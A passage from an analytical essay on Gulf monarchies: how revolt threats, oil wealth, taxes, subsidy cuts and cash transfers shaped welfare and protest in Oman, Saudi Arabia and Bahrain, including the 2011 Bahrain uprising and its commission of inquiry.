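The table gives the average effect over the following 15 years. The equality scores run from 0, where at least three quarters of people lack decent basic schooling or health care, to 4, where fewer than 5 percent do. Effects on enrollment are in percentage points. An asterisk marks estimates that differ significantly from zero at the 5 percent level.

| Threat and type of country | Predicted effect | Health equality | Education equality | Primary enrollment | Secondary enrollment | Threatened countries per estimate |
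|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center-seeking, oil-rich | Positive | +0.25* | +0.22* | +9.7* | +15.0* | 7–16 |
| Separatist, oil-rich | Unclear | +0.06 | +0.36* | −8.9* | +0.4 | 3–5 |
| Center-seeking, oil-poor | Unclear | −0.01 | −0.09 | −5.9* | −0.5 | 8–16 |
| Separatist, oil-poor | Negative | +0.05 | −0.12* | +11.5* | −5.5* | 4–7 |

Only center-seeking threats in oil-rich countries improved all four outcomes. Eibl and Hertog suggest this is because a ruler with oil can pay for both soldiers and teachers, while a poorer government has to choose. Repression increased after threats of every kind, so the oil-rich rulers seem to have used welfare alongside force.

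An increase of 15 percentage points in secondary enrollment is large, but a quarter of a point on a four-point health scale is modest. A second method, which treats oil income as a continuous quantity instead of dividing countries into two groups, implies a smaller gain in secondary enrollment, about 8 percentage points for a country with Oman's level of rent. It shows no clear pattern for primary enrollment, which Eibl and Hertog consider their weakest measure because many countries soon reached 100 percent.

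### Objections to the threat argument

The estimates rest on few countries. The result for secondary enrollment in threatened oil states is based on nine, and the estimates for separatist threats are based on three to seven. Small groups can produce odd results, such as the finding that education equality rose more in oil states after separatist threats than after center-seeking ones. Eibl and Hertog give that finding little weight, probably rightly, but the same caution applies to the estimates that support their argument.

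Hindsight may also have biased the ratings of how dangerous each movement was. V-Dem's experts often rate events decades later, when they know how the government reacted, and an expert who remembers a large welfare program may judge that the movement before it must have been serious. V-Dem's experts also rated health and education equality. The result for secondary schooling is more convincing because the enrollment figures come from a different source.

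Rulers may fund welfare for other reasons, such as copying their neighbors, following a foreign patron's advice or believing in public education. To reduce the influence of copying, Eibl and Hertog repeated their analysis without Middle Eastern countries, and again with only the first threatened country in each region. They also left out regimes that depended on foreign backing. The main findings largely held, though the result for education equality was not statistically significant in every version.

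Bad services could cause rebellion, so countries threatened by revolt may have differed from others from the start. Eibl and Hertog reply that if services worsened before a revolt, later improvement should be harder to detect, and that threatened countries had followed much the same path as the comparison countries before the threat. This answers part of the objection, but a government that had neglected its people could still have more room to improve than one that had already built schools.

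The argument has two further limits. The effect appears mainly after leftist movements, which demanded redistribution, and not clearly after religious or right-wing ones. Islamists have been among the main opponents of Gulf rulers since the left declined, so the finding may describe the 1960s better than the present. Eibl and Hertog also did not test whether unthreatened oil rulers provide less welfare than rulers without oil, so the claim that unthreatened oil rulers keep the rent to themselves by default remains an assumption.

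The outcomes they measured also leave out much of what Gulf states distribute. School enrollment does not measure public jobs or cheap electricity, although limited budget data show that subsidies rose most in threatened oil states. Later protests in Oman were mostly about jobs.

### The protests of 2011 and 2021

During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Omanis demonstrated in several towns, most prominently the industrial port of Sohar. They demanded work, better pay and an end to corruption, but most did not call for the removal of Sultan Qaboos. He promised tens of thousands of jobs and a monthly payment for people looking for work. He also dismissed ministers and gave the Council of Oman some legislative powers, while richer Gulf monarchies pledged aid. Security forces used violence against some protesters.

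The government responded faster than Eibl and Hertog's theory would suggest. Their argument is about "subversion" by organizations that can recruit and learn over time, and they doubt that brief unrest produces a systematic, lasting response. The Sohar protesters had no such organization, but they won real concessions within weeks. Qaboos may have remembered how his father fell, or the fall of the governments in Tunisia and Egypt may have prompted him to act before a movement could form.

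The concessions did not last as well as those of the 1970s. Noria Research notes that Oman has had to cut public employment since the mid-2010s. Average earnings are 97 percent higher in the public sector than in the private sector, so Omanis who cannot get government jobs are likely to earn much less. In May 2021 unemployed people and laid-off workers protested again, in Sohar and elsewhere. Sultan Haitham, who had succeeded Qaboos the year before, also promised jobs, some of them part-time or temporary, and subsidies for private employers who hired Omanis.

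These responses are easier to end than a school system. Oman's leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the late 1970s, but the government kept its schools and clinics open. Eibl and Hertog attribute this to the risk that closing them would give opponents a cause. By contrast, a government can hire fewer graduates each year without taking anything from those who already have jobs, and young people may take years to notice that their chances have worsened. The Intelligence Curse, an essay on AI, questions whether concessions to a threatened population last at all, since the regime can return to repression. Oman's health and education services are evidence against the strongest version of that claim, though its public jobs partly support the claim.

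### The income tax that starts in 2028

Oman will also start taxing some personal income on 1 January 2028, under a law Sultan Haitham issued on 22 June 2025. No other Gulf monarchy has a personal income tax. The tax is 5 percent of annual income above 42,000 rials (about $109,000) and applies to Omanis and foreigners alike, as Al-Farsi explains in *The Personal Income Tax Law* (2026). Exemptions reduce the tax further. Someone who earns 60,000 rials and spends 6,000 on school fees and 2,000 on a parent's medical bills would owe 500 rials, less than 1 percent of income.

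The tax targets roughly the top 1 percent of earners, and the IMF estimates that it will initially raise about 0.3 percent of GDP outside oil and gas, according to Zawya's *Tax reforms to drive Oman’s revenue growth*. The law still lacks the regulation that will set its procedures and the controls on several exemptions. The head of the Tax Authority had until the end of June 2026 to issue it, but Al-Farsi was still waiting for it in mid-October.

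Oman's two chambers seem to have had some effect on the income tax bill. In August 2024, KPMG's *Oman* (2024) relayed press reports of a draft with rates between 5 and 9 percent, which would have taxed foreigners on income above $100,000 and Omanis on income above $1 million. By November, a committee chairman in the elected Shura Council described a threshold of 30,000 rials (Times of Oman's *Individuals with salaries under OMR 2,500 to be exempted from Income Tax* (2024)). In January 2025, the chambers agreed to raise the threshold to 50,000 rials to protect the middle class, lower the rate to 5 percent and exempt end-of-service gratuities (Oman Observer's *Shura, State Council approve draft Income Tax Law, with suggestions* (2025)).

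The final law has the chambers' rate and a threshold between theirs and the earlier one, but it taxes the gratuities. It also taxes the bonuses paid to members of both chambers. The sultan could have ignored the chambers, and his ministers may have wanted a lower rate anyway. Even so, this is better evidence of influence than exists for most advisory councils in the Gulf, because a reader can compare what members asked for with what the sultan enacted.

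The sultan offered no new representation with the tax. The decree records only that he issued the law "after presentation to Majlis Oman", the two chambers together (Decree, 2025). Its four articles put the law into force, provide for the regulation, repeal older provisions and set the starting date.

This is a weak test of the idea that taxation leads to representation, because few people will pay and some of them are foreigners who could not vote anyway. Value-added tax is a stronger test because Omanis pay it whatever their income. In 2025 it raised 631 million rials, almost as much as the 658 million from the existing income tax on businesses, according to Zawya's *Oman*. Oman issued its VAT law in 2020, so Omanis began to pay more tax just as the legal changes of January 2021 weakened the Council of Oman. The government still gets most of its revenue from oil and gas, and may not yet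 need taxpayers' cooperation enough to bargain for it.

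## Saudi Arabia's new taxes and subsidy cuts

Oman's income tax will apply to about one earner in a hundred, but Saudi Arabia has imposed much more on ordinary citizens. Since 2016 its government has cut state employees' allowances, raised electricity prices and introduced a value-added tax, whose rate it tripled within three years. Saudi Arabia is therefore a better test than Oman of whether taxation leads people to demand a say in government. Saudis have complained about these measures, sometimes in large numbers, and the government has withdrawn or softened several of them. But it has offered no new representation. The king still appoints the whole Consultative Council, and municipal elections lapsed in the same period.

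### The spending of 2011

Saudi Arabia greatly increased benefits before it introduced new taxes and cut subsidies. King Abdullah returned to the country on 23 February 2011, twelve days after Egypt's president lost power, and announced unemployment insurance, housing loans and pay raises worth between $29 billion and $36 billion, The World reported. On 18 March, while petitioners were asking for an elected parliament and Shia citizens were marching in the Eastern Province, he ordered much more, including two months' extra salary for every government employee. The state promised job seekers 2,000 riyals (about $533) a month and set aside 250 billion riyals for 500,000 homes, according to Arab News. It also raised the minimum wage for its own employees from 2,185 to 3,000 riyals.

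Sources differ on the size of the package. Knowledge at Wharton's *To stave off Arab Spring revolts Saudi Arabia and fellow Gulf countries* adds $93 billion announced in March to $37 billion from February, for a total of $130 billion. MEED's *Saudi Arabia outlaws criticism of religious establishment* seems to include the earlier measures in the $93 billion.

The king spent some of the money on people who could help him keep order. He created 60,000 jobs in the Interior Ministry, promoted military officers and paid for new offices for the religious police. He also outlawed criticism of the religious establishment and did not grant the parliament that petitioners had requested. In the town of Omran, clashes with riot police injured about ten Shia protesters, according to a witness cited in The Express Tribune's *Saudi king orders $100 billion in social benefits*.

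Unemployment among citizens had reached 10.5 percent in 2010, and as much as 30 percent among people in their twenties. The package gave the unemployed some income, but the IMF noted that higher public pay and generous benefits discouraged Saudis from taking private jobs (bpb's *Arab Spring and labor markets*). The package also left the government with higher salaries to pay when oil prices fell.

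### The allowances cut in 2016 and restored in 2017

Oil fell as low as about $28 a barrel in 2016, when wages made up 45 percent of government spending. In September the cabinet cut ministers' salaries by 20 percent, froze public hiring and canceled bonuses and allowances. It aimed to cut wages to 40 percent of spending, according to MEED's *Saudi Arabia takes action on public sector wage bill*. Members of the Consultative Council lost 15 percent of their allowances for housing, furniture and cars. These were the first pay cuts for state employees, who made up about two thirds of working Saudis (Armenpress' *Saudi Arabia slashes ministers' pay, cuts public sector bonuses*).

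In April 2017, statements circulated on Twitter under the name "April 21 movement", along with calls for protests in four cities. The demands were the return of the benefits, a halt to the sale of shares in the state oil company Aramco, a constitutional monarchy, and the restoration of the religious police's powers. Security forces lined the streets of central Riyadh, and no demonstrations seem to have taken place. On 22 April the king restored the allowances (The Express Tribune, *Saudi Arabia restores perks to state employees, boosting markets*, 2017).

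Officials attributed the reversal to better budget figures for the first quarter. Oil had recovered to around $52, which made the allowances easier to afford, but this does not explain why the government restored them on the weekend of the planned protests. The timing could be a coincidence, though the presence of police in the streets suggests that officials took the calls to protest seriously. In June, on the day he made his son Mohammed bin Salman crown prince, the king backdated the payments to September 2016 (MEED's *Riyadh to return financial benefits to civil servants and military personnel*). A new heir would also have had reason to want the goodwill of state employees.

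So some Saudis did connect a loss of income with a demand for political change, as the theory expects. But the people making these demands probably disagreed with each other, since many supporters of a constitutional monarchy would not want stronger religious police. The king met the demand about pay but did not change the monarchy. He also dismissed the civil service minister after the anti-corruption agency found that the minister had hired his own unqualified son. The dismissal held one unpopular official accountable to the king, as petitions at a majlis can.

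### The Citizen's Account and VAT

Subsidizing electricity is an expensive way to help poor families, because a household in a large air-conditioned villa receives more of the subsidy than one in a small apartment. The government's alternative was the Citizen's Account, a monthly cash payment to low- and middle-income Saudi families. The government introduced it in 2017 to offset higher utility prices, according to AGSIW's *Saudi Arabia hikes its VAT but for how long*.

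In January 2018 the government introduced a 5 percent VAT and a new electricity tariff. It also gave state employees a cost-of-living allowance of 1,000 riyals (about $266) a month. Under the new tariff, households paid 18 halalas (0.18 riyals) per kilowatt-hour for the first 6,000 kilowatt-hours each month and 30 halalas per kilowatt-hour beyond that (Al-Shorouk's *السعودية تعلن زيادة في أسعار الكهرباء ابتداء من 1 يناير المقبل* (2026)).

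The first summer electricity bills drew many complaints. Radio Sawa (2018) reported more than 250,000 tweets under the hashtag "electricity bill" in June and said some bills had risen by over 250 percent. One prince asked how a villa that had stood empty since the start of Ramadan could have a bill of 21,000 riyals. A former member of the Consultative Council appealed to the king, and the chairman of its economy and energy committee said the council would ask the electricity regulator for the real causes of the high bills. The power company blamed air conditioning and the new tariff. The government did not reverse the household rates, but it then left them unchanged for nine years.

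The largest loss for many citizens came during the pandemic. In May 2020 the government announced that it would end the cost-of-living allowance in June and raise VAT to 15 percent on 1 July. It left the Citizen's Account unchanged (DW's *Riyadh slashes spending* (2020)), and Aramco cut domestic fuel prices by almost half. Shoppers stocked up before the VAT increase, including one Saudi, interviewed in a newspaper report reposted by Energy Bulletin, who had bought extra cat food.

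The average Saudi in the public sector earned 11,668 riyals a month in 2020. If such a person spent 8,000 riyals a month on taxed goods, the VAT increase cost them 800 riyals and the end of the allowance another 1,000, or roughly 15 percent of their salary before counting savings from cheaper fuel. These losses did not lead to a campaign like the one of April 2017. But the government had closed cinemas and restaurants and halted flights because of the virus, so a crowd would have been hard to assemble, and the emergency gave people a reason to accept sacrifices.

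By November 2026, the Citizen's Account was paying 3 billion riyals a month, an average of 1,469 riyals (about $390) per family (Okaz's *«حساب المواطن»: صرف دفعة نوفمبر لـ9.9 مليون مستفيد وتابع*). Counting dependants, it covered 9.9 million people, or about half of all Saudi citizens. At that rate the program costs 36 billion riyals a year, less than 3 percent of the spending planned for 2027. Akhbaar24 (2026) reported that on 25 November the king extended it and a supplementary payment for a year. Families know the payment depends on a royal order, which gives them a reason not to offend the government.

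### The electricity and water bills of 2027

Saudi Arabia had planned to run deficits even before the war began. In December 2025 the finance minister, Mohammed Al Jadaan, described a "deficit by design" that would last until 2028. The 2025 deficit was heading for 245 billion riyals, more than double the target (Zawya's *Saudi Arabia forecasts deficit of $44bln in 2026 budget* (2025)). The war then kept the 2026 deficit near that level, rather than the budgeted 165 billion.

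On 25 October 2026 the state utilities announced higher prices from 1 January 2027. Household electricity rates will rise by 3 halalas per kilowatt-hour, and customers will pay a new fixed fee of 70 to 100 riyals a month. Water bills will double or triple for most consumers, according to Realtid's *Saudiarabien höjer elpriserna rejält*, which cites the Financial Times. Monica Malik, chief economist at Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, considers these the most significant changes to utility subsidies since 2018.

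The king announced the same day that civil and military employees, pensioners, some bereaved relatives of people with social insurance, and households on social security will receive 500 riyals a month in compensation (The National's *Saudi Arabia announces support measures as electricity and water tariffs rise* (2026)).

For many of these families, the allowance is worth more than the price rise. Legit.ng's *Saudi Arabia Announces New Electricity and Water Tariff Changes, Sets Start Date* relays the example of a family that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 30 cubic meters of water a month. Its electricity will cost 280 riyals before tax. The same amount costs 180 riyals at the old rate, plus a meter charge that the new fixed fee replaces, so the increase is at most 100 riyals, or 115 with VAT. Asharq Al-Awsat puts the rise in such a family's water bill at no more than 67 riyals,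 including tax. The family will therefore pay up to 182 riyals more a month, but if one member works for the state, the allowance will leave it at least 318 riyals better off.

A Saudi who works for a private company faces the same bills without this allowance, though the family may qualify for the Citizen's Account. The government's main measure for this group is a wage rule in the Nitaqat program, which requires private companies to employ a certain share of Saudis. A Saudi counts in full toward that share only if he or she earns a minimum salary, which will rise from 4,000 riyals to 5,000 in mid-2027 and 6,000 a year later. Employers will pay for the raises, and some may hire fewer Saudis. Foreign residents, about 44 percent of the population, will pay the new tariffs and receive neither the allowance nor the Citizen's Account.

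The Arab News article *Saudi citizens welcome new financial support measures* quoted only people who praised the announcement, including a retired teacher who expected to receive the allowance. Their gratitude may be sincere, but someone who expected to lose money would have had good reason not to give their name to a newspaper.

### Citizens without a public job

In *When rentier patronage breaks down*, Steffen Hertog (2025) argues that young citizens without public jobs have become a new social class. The number of working-age citizens keeps growing, but budgets for public salaries do not. Existing public employees keep their posts, so most of the adjustment falls on people who have just left school or university. Hertog calls the public employees insiders and the citizens without public jobs outsiders.

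In *The End of the Old Social Contract in the Gulf*, Hertog (2023) traces male citizens' expectation of a government job to the oil boom of 1973. Young people in Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia have lost that expectation. Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE have more oil income per citizen and can keep hiring for longer, though Hertog expects them to face the same problem eventually.

Outsiders have to compete with migrants who accept much lower pay, while insiders benefit because those migrants keep the prices of building work, shopping and domestic help low. The table shows citizens' monthly wages in four countries, from national figures that Hertog collected. The last column is calculated from those figures.

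| State and year | Government job | Private job | Government pay higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, 2022 (median) | 733 dinars | 462 dinars | 59% |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | 11,668 riyals | 8,031 riyals | 45% |
| UAE, 2009 | 16,940 dirhams | 13,550 dirhams | 25% |
| Kuwait, 2015 | 1,481 dinars | 1,269 dinars | 17% |

The gap is widest in the two states with less oil money per citizen, and Noria Research's figure of 97 percent for Oman fits the same pattern. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the figures do not adjust for age or education. Part of the gap may come from public employees being older. Kuwait also supplements the pay of many citizens in private jobs.

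Average pay figures do not show how little the lowest-paid workers earn. More than a third of Bahrainis in private-sector jobs earned under 350 dinars (about $930) a month in 2022. At first, exclusion from public jobs in Bahrain mainly affected Shia citizens, but now most young Sunnis cannot get these jobs either.

Hertog cites protesters' demands as evidence that outsiders matter politically. He writes that most demonstrations in the Gulf over the previous decade or two had economic motives, and that protesters usually demanded government jobs or help finding better-paid private ones. Oman's protests of 2011 and 2021 fit this description. Outsiders may also gain from better treatment of migrants, because employers who can no longer trap and underpay foreign workers have less reason to prefer them. In the mid-2000s the Bahraini opposition movement Al-Wifaq, which had strong roots in the Shia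 working class, supported partially abolishing the sponsorship system. Hertog finds that labor organizations representing outsiders have begun to show solidarity with migrants.

Early rentier theorists expected citizens to compete for favors as individuals, families or tribes, because their income came from the state rather than from their place in the economy. They also expected inequality among citizens to matter little. Hertog argues that distribution itself creates classes, because the state gives some citizens a salary for life and leaves others in a labor market that it has filled with workers who accept lower pay. Citizens of a rentier state may therefore have opposing interests. A government clerk wants the public payroll protected, for example, while the clerk's unemployed nephew would gain if the government spent part of it on topping up private wages.

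The clerk and the nephew may also share a house, which limits how far they will fight each other. Hertog notes that many insiders have children who are outsiders. Another difficulty is that the best-known Saudi concession, in April 2017, restored money to state employees, and the 2026 allowance also favors them. Saudi outsiders may be a class in that they share an economic position, but they have no independent unions or parties through which to act on it.

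In January 2025 the government began offering state employees incentives to leave for private work (DW). That year it also replaced kafala visas with contract-based employment, although migrants still reported unpaid wages, according to Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026*. In November 2026 the king let the unemployment insurance fund support Saudi employees of certain companies for up to three months (The National, *Saudi Arabia approves $371bn budget as non-oil growth slows*, 2026). Hertog recommends a permanent top-up for low private-sector wages, modeled on the American Earned Income Tax Credit. He thinks minimum wages for citizens, such as the Nitaqat threshold, tend to make citizens less competitive against foreigners.

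### Why the cuts have not produced a movement for representation

Fear is an obvious reason. Saudi courts imprisoned the petitioners of 2004, and Freedom House found that arrests for peaceful speech continued in 2025, even after the authorities had freed dozens of social media users and activists. Yet Saudis still posted a quarter of a million tweets about electricity, so fear seems to discourage organizing and demanding a new political system more than complaining about a price. Repression also does not explain why the government pays so much compensation. If it relied entirely on its police, it would not have needed to restore allowances in 2017 or to overcompensate its employees for the 2027 tariffs.

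If repression is the main reason for the lack of public opposition, deeper cuts should lead to more arrests but few open protests, and calls for an elected parliament should return when the authorities ease repression. There is a precedent from 2003, when petitions multiplied while Crown Prince Abdullah was meeting with the signatories.

Compensation explains more of the government's behavior. The government has repeatedly paired higher prices with new payments, and it spared the Citizen's Account from cuts even in 2020. It has been more willing to reconsider building projects, and the 2026 budget did not mention Neom, the city it plans to build in the desert. Social change may have compensated people too. In 2018 the government let women drive and reopened cinemas, which gave many young Saudis freedoms they valued, though others resented the reforms and demanded that the religious police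 get their powers back. If this explanation is right, the first to protest should be people who do not receive the payments, such as private-sector employees who earn too much for the Citizen's Account. They would ask for allowances or better jobs, and a new transfer would quiet them.

The third possibility is that Saudis have not lost enough to make a political campaign worth the risk. This fits the 2027 tariffs, which leave many state employees better off. It fits 2020 less well, because a typical state employee may have lost around 15 percent of a month's pay, although the pandemic makes that year a poor test. If the size of the loss determines whether people protest, a transfer should prevent protest only when it covers the loss. Demands for a say in government should then grow as more households pay the state more than they receive from it, even if the government adds concerts and cinemas.

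The explanations overlap, because a transfer also reduces the net loss and fear makes people tolerate larger losses. Still, repression seems to best explain the absence of an organized demand for representation, while compensation and modest losses help explain why complaints about money have usually faded. The government can probably postpone a harder test for some years, since it expects public debt to reach only 35.9 percent of GDP at the end of 2027, with about 399 billion riyals in reserves at the central bank (Gulf News' *$371 billion in spending*). A smaller test begins in January 2027. If compensation has prevented unrest, complaints about the new bills should come mostly from Saudis in private jobs, who will pay the same tariff as government employees without the extra 500 riyals a month.

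## Bahrain's 2011 uprising

Bahrain's government also tried paying its citizens in February 2011. Within two weeks, by common estimates, about 100,000 people marched against it, in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens. The government ended the uprising by force with its neighbors' help, and later barred the main opposition movement from parliament.

The ruling Al Khalifa family is Sunni. The state publishes no figures on sect, but a 2009 survey by the political scientist Justin Gengler put the Shia share at close to 60 percent.

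### The charter of 2001 and the constitution of 2002

Protesters spent much of the 1990s demanding the return of the parliament that the ruling family had closed in 1975. Hamad bin Isa Al Khalifa, who became ruler in 1999, released political prisoners and let exiles come home. In February 2001 he held a referendum on a National Action Charter, which 98.4 percent of voters approved. The charter described a legislature with an elected chamber that would make laws and a second chamber of experienced people who would give advice.

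A year later, on 14 February 2002, Hamad took the title of king and issued a new constitution without another vote. It gave the appointed chamber 40 members, as many as the elected House of Representatives, and required both to approve a law. If they kept disagreeing, they would vote together in a joint session. The opposition accused the king of breaking his promise, since the appointed "advisers" could now block the elected deputies. The charter had not specified the two chambers' powers, so the king could claim to have kept to it, but few of those who voted for it can have expected the appointed chamber to have this much power.

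Al-Wefaq (also spelled Al-Wifaq), a Shia Islamist movement, was the largest opposition group. It boycotted the 2002 election, then won 17 of the 40 elected seats in 2006 and 18 in 2010. The government had drawn some districts in the mainly Sunni south with only a small fraction as many voters as Shia districts in the north, which helped keep Al-Wefaq below a majority.

Even a fairer electoral map would have given Al-Wefaq little power. Its 18 deputies made up less than a quarter of the 80 members in a joint session, and removing a minister took 27 of the House's 40 votes. Al-Wefaq's leaders therefore had to defend taking part to their supporters with almost no laws to show for it, while more radical groups kept up the boycott.

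### From 14 February to the emergency

Activists called for protests on 14 February 2011, the tenth anniversary of the charter referendum. On 11 February, the day Egypt's president resigned, King Hamad ordered a grant of 1,000 dinars (about $2,650) for every Bahraini family. At 2022 wages, that was a little over one month's pay for a typical government employee and about two months' pay for a typical citizen in a private-sector job.

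Police killed one protester on 14 February and another at his funeral the next day. The mourners then occupied the Pearl Roundabout, a traffic junction in Manama with a tall monument in the middle, and put up tents. Before dawn on 17 February the police stormed the camp, and four people died. Soldiers fired on marchers the following day.

The protesters had mostly demanded a new constitution and an elected government. After the killings, many more people joined and some began to chant for the fall of the monarchy. The Commission of Inquiry that later examined these events concluded that the use of lethal force had caused both changes.

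Crown Prince Salman, seen as the ruling family's reformer, offered a dialogue on 18 February. The army withdrew the next day, and protesters returned to the roundabout. The king released several hundred prisoners, replaced some ministers and reduced citizens' housing debts by a quarter. In early March the interior minister promised 20,000 new jobs in his ministry, whose forces had just fired on protesters from the group most in need of work.

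The talks stalled over preconditions. Al-Wefaq and its allies wanted the cabinet to resign and voters to elect an assembly to write a new constitution, while the crown prince wanted to start without preconditions. On 13 March he publicly named seven subjects for negotiation, including a parliament with full powers, a government that reflected the will of the people, and fairer electoral districts. The same day, protesters blocked the road to the financial district and fought police.

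The commission believed that accepting the crown prince's offer could have opened the way to real reform and prevented much of what followed. But he might not have been able to deliver what he offered, because the king's uncle, prime minister since 1971, opposed concessions and controlled most of the government. The opposition also remembered 2001, when it had trusted a promise with few details.

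About 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 Emirati police drove across the causeway from Saudi Arabia on 14 March, as part of a joint force of the Gulf monarchies. The next day the king declared a three-month "State of National Safety", a form of emergency rule. Bahraini forces cleared the roundabout on 16 March, and two days later the government demolished the monument. The foreign troops mainly guarded important sites, which freed Bahrain's own forces for the crackdown. Their arrival also showed the opposition that Saudi Arabia would not let the Al Khalifa fall, no matter how large the protests were.

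### The general strike

The General Federation of Bahrain Trade Unions called a general strike for 20 February and suspended it within a day or so because the army had withdrawn. It called a second strike on 13 March, which lasted until 22 March. Thousands of people stayed away from schools, hospitals, factories and the telephone company. The strikers won no political concession, and employers then dismissed many of them.

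A strike by citizens should have had a better chance in Bahrain than elsewhere in the Gulf. Bahrainis had legal unions and did more of their country's industrial work than Kuwaitis or Qataris did in theirs. But strikers could not cut off most of the government's income, which came from Abu Safah, an offshore oilfield that Bahrain shares with Saudi Arabia. The Saudi state company Aramco operates the field and sends Bahrain half the proceeds, so no Bahraini union could have shut it down. In the private sector, foreigners did most of the work and risked deportation if they joined the strike.

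Soldiers were on the streets for most of the strike, so it is an imperfect test of labor as leverage. Martial law might also have broken a strike in a country that depended on its workers' taxes. But Bahrain's government did not depend on such taxes and could wait, while the strikers needed their wages to feed their families. They could inconvenience the country without costing the rulers much money.

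The dismissals show the same imbalance. According to Wikipedia's *Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry*, more than 4,000 people lost their jobs for taking part in the protests. Some had been on strike, and others had attended a demonstration or criticized the government online. The commission's report covered individual ministries and large companies, including Aluminium Bahrain, the telephone company Batelco and the airline Gulf Air, and considered the strikes lawful. Where the state is the main employer or owns part of the main companies, the government can punish citizens by taking away their jobs. Most of those dismissed eventually returned to work, after unions abroad had complained to the International Labour Organization and the United States government.

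### What the Commission of Inquiry found

On 1 July 2011 King Hamad appointed five foreign lawyers to investigate the crackdown he had ordered. Their chairman was Cherif Bassiouni, an Egyptian-American professor of criminal law, and the members included a former president of the International Criminal Court. They collected about 9,000 testimonies. On 23 November they presented the *Report of the Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry* (Bassiouni, Rodley and colleagues, 2011) at a ceremony the king attended.

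Bassiouni and colleagues counted 35 deaths connected with the events between 14 February and 15 April. They held the security forces responsible for 19, including five people who died of torture. They could not establish who had killed nine others. Five of the 35 were police officers or soldiers and four were foreign workers, and demonstrators or other civilians had killed some of them. Wikipedia reports a total of 46 deaths, including 11 later ones.

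The authorities detained 2,929 people under the emergency decree. Masked men often arrested them at night, breaking down doors and terrifying their families. The commission received 559 complaints of mistreatment in custody, all but nine of them from Shia. Detainees described beatings, electric shocks, forced standing, lack of sleep and insults to their religion. The commission had forensic doctors examine some detainees, and concluded that two security agencies had systematically mistreated detainees, in many cases to obtain confessions. Special courts with military judges tried many of the accused. In June one of these courts sentenced eight opposition leaders and activists to life in prison.

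Human Rights Watch's *Bahrain* (2011) stressed the report's phrase "culture of impunity", meaning that officials who abused people did not expect to be punished. The king conceded the point only partly in *King Hamad bin Isa Al Khalifa on the report*, a response published by the Oxford Business Group. He acknowledged "serious shortcomings on the part of some organs of our government" but emphasized the need to restore order in the face of violence and intimidation.

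No other Gulf ruler has let outsiders examine his security forces so thoroughly, and few rulers anywhere have sat through a public reading of such findings. But the commission could only make recommendations. A year later, according to Amnesty International's *Bahrain*, scores of activists were still in prison, and investigations of torture and killings had been inadequate. The Bahrain Center for Human Rights titled its assessment of the government's response, made a decade after the report, *Cosmetic Reforms* (2023).

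The government blamed Iran for the uprising. In March 2011 the king said Bahrain had defeated a foreign plot decades in the making, and officials accused Iran of inciting and directing the protesters. Many Sunnis believed the accusation. They knew of Iran's old claim to the island, Iranian broadcasters praised the protests in Arabic, and in 1981 the Bahraini authorities had uncovered a coup plot by a group with Iranian links.

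The commissioners found that the government's evidence did not establish a discernible link between Iran and specific incidents in February and March. Much of that evidence came from intelligence sources they could not check. The commission found only a lack of proof for those two months, though Waging Nonviolence's *BICI unable to stop the uprising in Bahrain* says this settled the matter "once and for all". Militants with Iranian backing did attack Bahraini police in later years. Still, the government had a strong motive to produce evidence of Iranian direction and failed to convince a commission it had chosen itself, and events in Bahrain since 2001 easily explain the protesters' demands.

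### Why the payments did not work

A simple rentier explanation is that Bahrain had too little money to distribute. It has much less oil per citizen than Kuwait, Qatar or the UAE, and the uprising came when housing and good jobs were scarce. Oman, the other relatively poor Gulf monarchy, also had large protests that year. If this explanation is right, a bigger grant might have kept people from protesting.

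On 10 March 2011 the Gulf monarchies' foreign ministers promised Bahrain and Oman $10 billion each over ten years, mainly for housing and infrastructure. For Bahrain that meant about $1,750 per citizen a year, much less than Kuwait spends on each of its citizens. The four richer monarchies were sharing rent with the two that had least, partly to stop protest from spreading across their borders. The protests in Bahrain continued, and Saudi troops arrived four days after the promise. The package could hardly have calmed anyone by then, because the projects would take years to build. But it made the Al Khalifa more dependent on Saudi Arabia, which already ran their most important oilfield.

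Jobs and money met much of what the protesters in Sohar, Oman, wanted, but in Bahrain the main demands concerned the constitution, and the government's payments didn't address them. Shia Bahrainis had economic grievances too, but they could see that the king, who gave every family 1,000 dinars in February, was not obliged to give anything more.

A second explanation is that Shia objected to how the state distributed its money. They complained that it favored Sunnis in housing and public jobs and kept Shia out of the army and police almost entirely. A grant to every family does not change that. On this view, the government should have shared its money and jobs more fairly, and we would expect well-off Shia to have been noticeably more content than poorer Shia. The third explanation is that Shia opposed the government mainly because they had no say in it, in which case prosperity should have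 made little difference to their opposition.

Gengler had data that could help separate these. In early 2009, two years before the uprising, he ran what he describes as the first mass political survey of Bahraini citizens. Interviewers visited a random sample of households across the country and completed more than 400 interviews. They asked about each household's economic situation and its members' jobs, religion, and views of the government and of political action. Rentier theory predicts that people who are better off will be more satisfied with the government and less inclined to act against it. Gengler tested this statistically, allowing for differences such as age and education.

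Material well-being was a poor predictor of political attitudes, and sect was a much better one. Shia respondents with comfortable incomes did not reliably support the government. Sunnis generally viewed it more favorably, but Gengler doubts that the state had simply bought their support. Many feared what a Shia majority would do with power, and they could value the Al Khalifa as protection even while complaining about prices. Gengler concludes in *Group Conflict and Political Mobilization in Bahrain and the Arab Gulf* (2015) that the state does not offer the rentier bargain to all citizens equally, and that some would refuse it anyway.

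Dividing the survey sample by sect leaves perhaps 200 people in each group, so a moderate effect of income could easily go undetected. Some respondents must also have hidden their opinions from a stranger at the door. And none of them had experienced a Bahrain in which Shia had equal access to army posts and housing, so the survey cannot show how they would have felt about the government under those conditions. The survey is strongest as evidence against the first explanation, because if a lack of money were the whole problem, Shia who had money should have viewed the government differently from those who did not.

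Unequal treatment and political exclusion are harder to separate, and perhaps a strict separation isn't useful. A Shia engineer with a good salary could still resent that the army would never accept his son, and he might reasonably conclude that only an elected government would change this. A cash payment would not resolve his grievance, even though it is about distribution.

The uprising also complicates Eibl and Hertog's argument that mass movements frighten the rulers of oil states into broad welfare spending. Bahrain's rulers faced such a movement and did spend, but they also dismissed its supporters from their jobs. A ruler who can identify the opposition by sect may find it cheaper to reward the other sect.

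### Police and soldiers from abroad

Rulers usually fall when their soldiers refuse to shoot protesters. In early 2011, the armies of Tunisia and Egypt refused to fire on the crowds to save their presidents, partly because ordinary soldiers came from the same families and neighborhoods as the protesters. Bahrain's rulers had made such a refusal much less likely.

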